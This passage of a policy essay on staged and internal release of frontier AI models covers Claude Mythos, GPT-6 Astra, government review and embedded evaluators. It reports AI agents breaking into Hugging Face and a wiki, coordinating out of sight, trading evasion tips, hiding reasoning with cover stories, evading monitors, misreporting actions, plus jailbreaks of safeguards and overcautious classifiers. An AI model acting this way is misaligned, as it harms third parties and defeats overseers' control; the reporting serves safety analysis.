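The Cornell team also scored the credibility of each model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase of 0.19 points between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a weak reason, because OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which was released in May.

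Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce propaganda for each, showing that misuse was possible. OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, though it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

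Detecting GPT-2's writing turned out to be hard. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. The difference matters because most text is genuine. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 articles, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the fakes and 95 percent of the real ones. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 real articles, so more than four in five of the articles it flags are real. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag only about 10 real articles. OpenAI concluded that detectors need to be combined with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It published its own detector even though this made it easier for people to learn how to evade it.

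While OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, other groups were building their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers of similar models also held back their largest versions, so OpenAI's example had some influence. But two master's students at Brown University trained a model of the same size and published the weights before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students adapted code from a similar system and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. They had no experience with language models, and their model matched GPT-2 on most tests.

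The students argued that many other people could do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Their release largely defeated the purpose of withholding the full GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule and published the full model in November, saying it wanted to give other developers a "test case of a full staged release process". It concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with research partners, would probably be a key part of responsible publication.

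In hindsight, the fear of GPT-2 looks exaggerated. Mistral's Large 4, which anyone can now download, has more than 600 times as many parameters. OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as later models produced more reliable and coherent text, and that prediction has held up better. In 2026 Anthropic described fraud, hacking and surveillance operations that had used Claude. It is hard to say whether the nine months of staging prevented any harm, because GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much.

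### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first

Mythos Preview was much more dangerous to release. Within weeks, it had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available for the time being. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the 11 partners that got access, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

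Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on, so that one repair would protect a large number of people. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave Google, a competitor, access to its strongest model, which suggests that it cared about more than keeping its lead.

By May 22, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's first update. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests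 had run five million times without catching it.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and had these results by late May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
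| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If people confirm the remaining estimates at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the flaws are real and serious, and maintainers had patched about 2 percent of those. Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought it had missed some that maintainers made without announcing them, but it also called the low number of patches a sign of a real problem. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using a weaker Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

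How much a head start helps defenders therefore depends on how many flaws they can fix in that time. With hindsight, Anthropic might have improved security more by giving a larger share of the money to the people who write and check the patches, though the partners could also use Mythos Preview for some of that work.

### How long the head start lasted

Other companies did not need to copy Mythos Preview to match it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in models' ability to program and work independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Ordinary improvements to any developer's models will therefore probably make them better at hacking too.

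On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when the user gave it more guidance.

In AISI's later tests of the two leading models, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. But Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

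The protection that a restricted stage gives lasts for the shorter of two periods:

head start = the smaller of (time until the developer widens access, time until someone else offers the same ability)

Anthropic waited 63 days before releasing a model of this class to the public on June 9. If GPT-5.5 was a full substitute, the defenders' head start ended after 23 days at most, and the other 40 days of restriction added little. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer, but at most the 65 days between Anthropic's first internal use of the model on February 24 and Willison's post.

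Even 65 days is short for this kind of work. Security researchers customarily keep a newly discovered flaw secret for up to 90 days so that developers can fix it and users can install the fix. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so maintainers who received a report more than nine days after the announcement would typically still have been working on a patch when Willison wrote.

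GPT-5.5 may not have been a full substitute, so some of the head start probably survived. An attacker would have had to get around the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI had built into its models. On June 2, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected "many other AI companies" to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That could be right about most companies, but the forecast still looks too relaxed, because attackers need only one company to have such a model.

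For the same reason, a restricted stage can't usefully last much longer than the developer's lead in the dangerous ability, even if the repairs take longer. Once a rival has caught up, the case for keeping customers out is much weaker, though the developer can still learn about its own safeguards because other people will attack them in ways it didn't think of.

### Opening Mythos to the public

Anthropic widened access in several steps, and the US government reversed one of them:

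| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model |
|---|---|
| April 7 | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, subject to security checks |
| June 9 | Everyone can use Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners can use Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody, after the government imposes export controls |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
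| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. The most important are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, and admitted that they would block some harmless work.

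Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make a jailbreak take so much time and effort to develop that it could notice the attempt before many people used the jailbreak. It did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable.

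Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it blocked access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the government stopped people from doing something with Fable 5 that they could already do with other models. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them extraordinarily strong. A new classifier now blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

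The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to stop a release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to play down a serious failure or for a government to overreact to a minor one.

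### GPT-6 Astra and its "Critical" rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public at once but restricted what people could do with it. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated this high.

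OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave strong evidence that the model could exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

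OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it did not restart one large run until August 28. Astra came out on September 3. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says users could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but could not create exploits. A small group of testers would get access to the advanced hacking abilities first, followed by trusted defenders in the Daybreak Blue program.

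A developer loses fewer customers by blocking functions than by limiting a model to fifty organizations, but the safeguards have to work from the first day. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If refusals were the only safeguard, Astra would comply with about one attempt in 12. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors accounts and makes the model stricter with users it considers risky.

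Choosing trustworthy users doesn't stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own. To test for this, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat this way, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of these tests. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools, and automatically stops work that looks unauthorized.

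OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports Pachocki's warning that such monitoring is becoming less reliable. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A developer learns from each stage only what its monitors detect, so staged release will become less informative if models become harder to monitor.

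### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the new model was less honest than Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

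OpenAI said its new model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company found the problems in its own tests, so it could stop the release before any customers relied on the model. A rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the last one is fairly easy to apply, but following it doesn't show that the last one was safe enough.

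The decision to hold the model back probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a model that misreports its work and acts without permission is a bad product. A better test of OpenAI's caution would be whether it held back a model that customers badly wanted and that no successor could soon replace.

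In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it peculiar that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Without audits, the public learns about a canceled release only if the company or its staff disclose it.

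### The argument against delaying public release

Some people who worry about AI think that holding models back from the public can make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, concentrates on internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. It argues as follows:

1. A developer will use its best model internally to build the next one before the public sees either.
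2. If the internal model has bad aims, or serves only a few people, it can pass those aims on to its successor.
3. By the time the developer tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to appear safe, outmaneuver the people who want to stop it, or escape.
4. A safety check just before public release therefore comes too late to prevent the worst outcomes.

Delaying a model's public release widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else knows about. Governments and the public then have less time to react, a few people control the strongest systems, and outside safety researchers must work with older models. The post recommends a delay only if the developer also slows development and its own use of the model. For models that can automate AI research, it favors public release before companies use them for that research.

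Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 15 weeks before releasing Fable 5, long enough for frontier effective compute to nearly double at the growth rates assumed earlier. The post argues that Anthropic should probably have released the model soon after training it, and that a limited program such as Glasswing misses most of the benefits of full release. The post also raises a concern about laws that apply at public release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk report before they release a frontier model, which may encourage them to keep using it internally in the meantime.

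The clearest argument for staged release is that it limits misuse. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without strong safeguards in February, criminals could have looked for the same 10,000 flaws at the same time as the defenders. The post considers the risk of a catastrophe from such models quite low, but ordinary cyberattacks can still do a lot of damage. It accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short run but finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because more defenders can prepare when everyone has access and because sudden jumps in public models are themselves dangerous.

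Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A careful developer with a short lead over a rival with more chips may well disagree, since wide access could use up the time it needs for precautions. Blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, would reduce how much public release helps rivals.

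One reader of the post concluded that developers should delay development and internal use as well as public release. Another thought that a takeover by an internally deployed model was much more likely than one by a public model. Neither view really contradicts the post, which also treats internal use as the critical moment and accepts that delaying public release might be a useful first step toward delaying development and internal use.

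The argument is most convincing for models that can do AI research. It is less convincing for models with a dangerous skill such as hacking, where the main threat comes from outsiders. It also doesn't apply to delays that also hold back the developer. OpenAI slowed Astra's development along with its release, and now requires a model to pass an alignment test before OpenAI staff can use it. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model in research serves a similar purpose. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge, because the argument applies only if OpenAI kept using the model internally.

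### Government testing before release

A government can reduce the gap in knowledge by having its own experts test a model before it is opened to everyone. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

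On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a broader review framework within 60 days. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and certain "trusted partners" can also get early access. By its terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement. The government will classify its tests of hacking ability and the threshold for which models the review covers.

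Participation in the review is voluntary, but the restrictions on Fable 5 came only ten days after the order. Companies now know that if they skip the review, the government can take their model off the market within days, which gives them a good reason to take part. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them an advance look at a model built for cybersecurity.

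The White House said in early August that the framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order had not classified the framework itself, but an official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

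There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and attackers could learn which methods worry the government most. These reasons hardly apply to the rules on confidentiality or to the choice of trusted partners. Companies chosen as partners can repair their software before anyone else, and they see a competitor's or supplier's new model up to a month early. If the list of partners stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government chose the organizations that most need protection or the ones with the best connections.

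## What secrecy costs: powerful models kept inside companies

The US government's voluntary review takes place in the last 30 days before a release. A model that its developer never plans to release may get no review, even though the developer's staff can use it every day.

### How a withheld model still speeds up the race

A developer can use a new model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor without selling access to it. In the one-year example, the time the rival needs to catch up depends only on the two sides' hardware and methods, so keeping a model from the public changes that time only if it changes how fast either side's hardware or methods improve.

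Withholding a model may speed up research at first. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If it stops selling its best model and moves half of the customers' chips to research, its researchers immediately get 50 percent more compute. But the company then earns less and can buy fewer new chips, so the boost may not last. A developer that expects AI to do most of its research within a year might still find this worthwhile.

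Meanwhile, outsiders fall further behind what insiders know. A rough measure of the gap is

hidden progress = time from first internal use to release × pace of progress

The pace seems to have risen. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 15 weeks before it released Fable 5. A wait of that length hides more when progress is faster:

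| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Progress hidden by a 15-week wait, at the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Same | 15 weeks |
| 1.3 times | 20 weeks |
| 2 times | 30 weeks |
| 3 times | 45 weeks |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, so models that outsiders can't see may be much of why the gap is growing. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

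### Staff who doubt that some models can ever come out

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, November 24). These people said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests because their reasoning had improved so rapidly. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

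The people Mills spoke to described three options:

- Keep future frontier models for internal use only.
- Stop training new ones.
- Keep the models inside the companies but sell products that draw on them, in fields such as business, science and mathematics.

Under the first option, the models that staff trust least would be building the next model, which is the work where a badly behaved model could do the most lasting damage. Stopping training would deal with that danger, but a company that stopped alone could soon lose its lead. Selling products would bring in money and spread some of the benefits, but the companies would still use the models internally, and customers would know even less than they do now about what the underlying model can do.

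OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply was about releases, but OpenAI also now requires a model to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use it. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also pointed to its delay of pretraining.

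The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. Some sources think researchers can fix the problems, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's training delay are some evidence against that fear, though neither company gave up very much.

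### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running safety tests on unreleased models when a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

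The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many of them understood that their task did not call for attacks on real businesses, but most carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already doing the same. Another declined to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Of about 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

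Restricting who could buy the models would not have prevented this, since OpenAI was the only user. The incident supports Marius Hobbhahn's view that a capable model can do harm before its developer offers it to anyone. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to train internal models not to try to escape, or else not build them.

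The damage was small and nobody was hurt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive nevertheless worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a guess, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he also says that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. A more favorable reading is that tests exist to reveal such behavior, and OpenAI paused some training after these tests did, although they also harmed another company.

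Outside researchers had already warned of something similar. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This is good evidence that outsiders can find dangers in unreleased models if companies let them look, but a warning doesn't help much if the companies can't or don't act on it in time.

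### Fewer people to find faults

Some faults are so rare that only heavy use reveals them. If a model does something dangerous in one of every million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. With 10 million public conversations a day, it would happen about ten times on the first day, and somebody would probably report it. For example, Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, even though paid testers had spent a long time looking for faults beforehand.

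Public use exposes a model's faults by letting them affect real people, so it is a poor way to find a fault that could kill someone. It can also miss some of the faults that matter most in an internal model. For example, ordinary customers would never notice that a model does subtly worse work on AI safety research than on other research, because they don't ask it to do safety research. Employees and outside experts with the same access might notice.

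Experts can find faults in a company's reasoning as well as in its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and its wording. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion, it would have avoided this criticism and might have continued to trust the survey.

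### Warnings that come late or not at all

The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. An earlier episode stayed secret longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to trade tips on evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI did not disclose this, and researchers found out later. If OpenAI had told other companies promptly, they could have looked for similar activity on their own sites.

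A company can also disclose a danger but make it sound more distant than its own staff think it is. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic added that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

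The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic's policy treats an apparent doubling in the pace of AI progress as one sign that a model is "highly capable", and a reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely short of that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

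### Power for insiders, and suspicion among rivals

A developer that keeps its best model to itself also keeps whatever advantage the model gives. Outsiders may learn how good the model is if the developer publishes a result it produced, such as a proof of an open mathematical problem. But a company could also use such a model to trade on financial markets, look for flaws in a competitor's software or plan a lobbying campaign, and say nothing about it. Its targets would have to defend themselves with weaker tools, without knowing how capable the model was.

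Secrecy also concentrates power within a company. If only a few people work with a model, they decide what it does, and hardly anyone could notice if one of them trained it to serve that person's own interests. Release only partly solves this, because a company that sells a model can still keep the strongest version for itself. The best protection at present is probably that several companies have models of similar strength, so none can be confident that its secret model is the strongest. That protection comes from the race and would disappear if one company pulled far ahead.

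Competing developers have a reason to guess high when they can't see what a rival has. METR's range for Anthropic is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which means between about 16 months' and three years' worth of progress in a year. A competitor that plans for the worst will prepare for three years' worth, much as the United States once prepared for Soviet missiles that did not exist. Anthropic may then speed up in response. Disclosure calms rivals only if the truth is less alarming than what they imagined, and news that a company is progressing at twice the old rate may further alarm rivals who had guessed lower.

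### Could one company pull ahead in secret?

Suppose two companies are level, and one uses an internal model to triple its pace of progress. After six months, it has made 18 months' worth of progress and is a year ahead of its rival. If it releases nothing during that time, neither the rival nor the government may know. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint among rivals can depend on the hidden period being short, so a company that could conceal half a year of such progress might make mutual restraint impossible.

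A company might hide a breakthrough because announcing it could push competitors to spend more, tempt foreign spies to steal the model, or lead the government to shut the project down or take control of it. The company would also need publicity less than companies do today. If AI systems do most of the research, it has fewer recruits to impress, and it can pay its bills by selling older models.

AI workers may also make secrets easier to keep. The Manhattan Project employed many thousands of people, any of whom could have talked. A company whose researchers are mostly AI agents could limit full knowledge of its work to a few dozen people, read everything the agents write and erase the agents' memories. It could have other agents watch its staff for leaks. Satellite photographs would reveal little, because data centers that run secret research look similar to those that serve customers.

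A company may struggle to leap ahead in secret or to profit much from doing so. Frontier training costs billions of dollars, and investors pay for visible growth. A company that held back its best product for a year would have to persuade them to wait or tell them about the product. It might also need customers to provide feedback and examples of real work. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably learn something even if the public did not. A sudden leap might not happen, because research still depends on people to choose directions and check results. Even if it did, it might be worth less than the company hoped if slightly weaker models can do most of the same work for less money.

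Employees already talk, as the Axios article shows, but one who announces that a model is tripling the pace of research will sound like the many people who have exaggerated what AI can do. To convince people, a whistleblower would probably need internal documents or a record of what the model did, and taking those could mean breaking a contract or the law.

A leap that nobody outside the companies knows about seems unlikely, but partial secrecy already exists. Outsiders know that progress inside the leading companies has sped up, because Amodei and others have said so, but they don't know how strong the best internal models are or what the companies use them for. People who have to decide whether to slow the race down would need to know both.

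### What the law requires about internal use

Most existing laws on frontier AI apply when a company releases a model. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and requires risk assessments and security measures for models on the EU market.

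SB 53 covers internal use in two ways. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, such as the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't read these summaries. State officials may learn from them that a powerful unreleased model exists, but have to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous it is.

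The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore conclude that some alarming episodes are not reportable.

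Some people want developers to pay for the harm their models cause. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such liability could delay public releases without limiting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. The Hugging Face incident weakens that argument. A company that had to pay for break-ins by its test agents would have a financial reason to be careful before release as well as after.

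### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can also let a few trusted outsiders see what it won't publish. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, when Amodei called for embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Nolan reports that they will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without its editorial control. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

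Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. METR has its own rules for protecting such secrets. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's answers (METR, 2026).

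METR was the first group to get this kind of access. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks on the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

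METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So the promise of no editorial control covers METR's conclusions better than its evidence. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

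Anthropic has a serious reason to redact evidence about how AI speeds up research. Such evidence probably reveals some of the methods, and a rival with more chips could use them. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR saw the full evidence, so it can at least judge whether a redaction hides bad news. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

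*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not properly independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

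METR's dependence on goodwill has also affected how it works. It offered the four companies in its study a "silent exit option", which let them withdraw without publicity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies influenced this choice. It also says that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text, because METR judged them less relevant to its conclusions. But METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. Social ties have not made METR uncritical, although nobody can know what a more distant evaluator would have said.

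Paying for evaluation can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, helps businesses adopt AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. A firm with that much invested alongside Anthropic may hesitate to publish a finding that would end the partnership. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

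Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can fine the bank or close it, while an evaluator such as METR can only publish its view or leave. Confidential disclosure to a government would give the information to someone who can act on it. But the government would also learn when a company has a model worth taking over, and a state that secretly controls the strongest model concentrates power more than a company that does.

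In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Anthropic could then no longer remove them, which would answer the complaint about authority. But the law would not by itself increase the number of people able to do the work, and every other frontier developer would need its own team.

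## Shared limits as an alternative to racing

Evaluators inside every frontier developer could warn the public, and they might also be able to confirm that each company was keeping to a common limit. If they could, all the companies could slow down together without having to take their competitors' word for it.

In the one-year example, the careful developer has 4 units of effective compute and its rival has 3. The careful developer would lose its lead if it alone stopped training for three months, but if both stopped, it would still have the better model when they started again. New chips keep arriving during the pause, so it would resume with 5.3 units to the rival's 4.2, the same lead it would have had by then without a pause.

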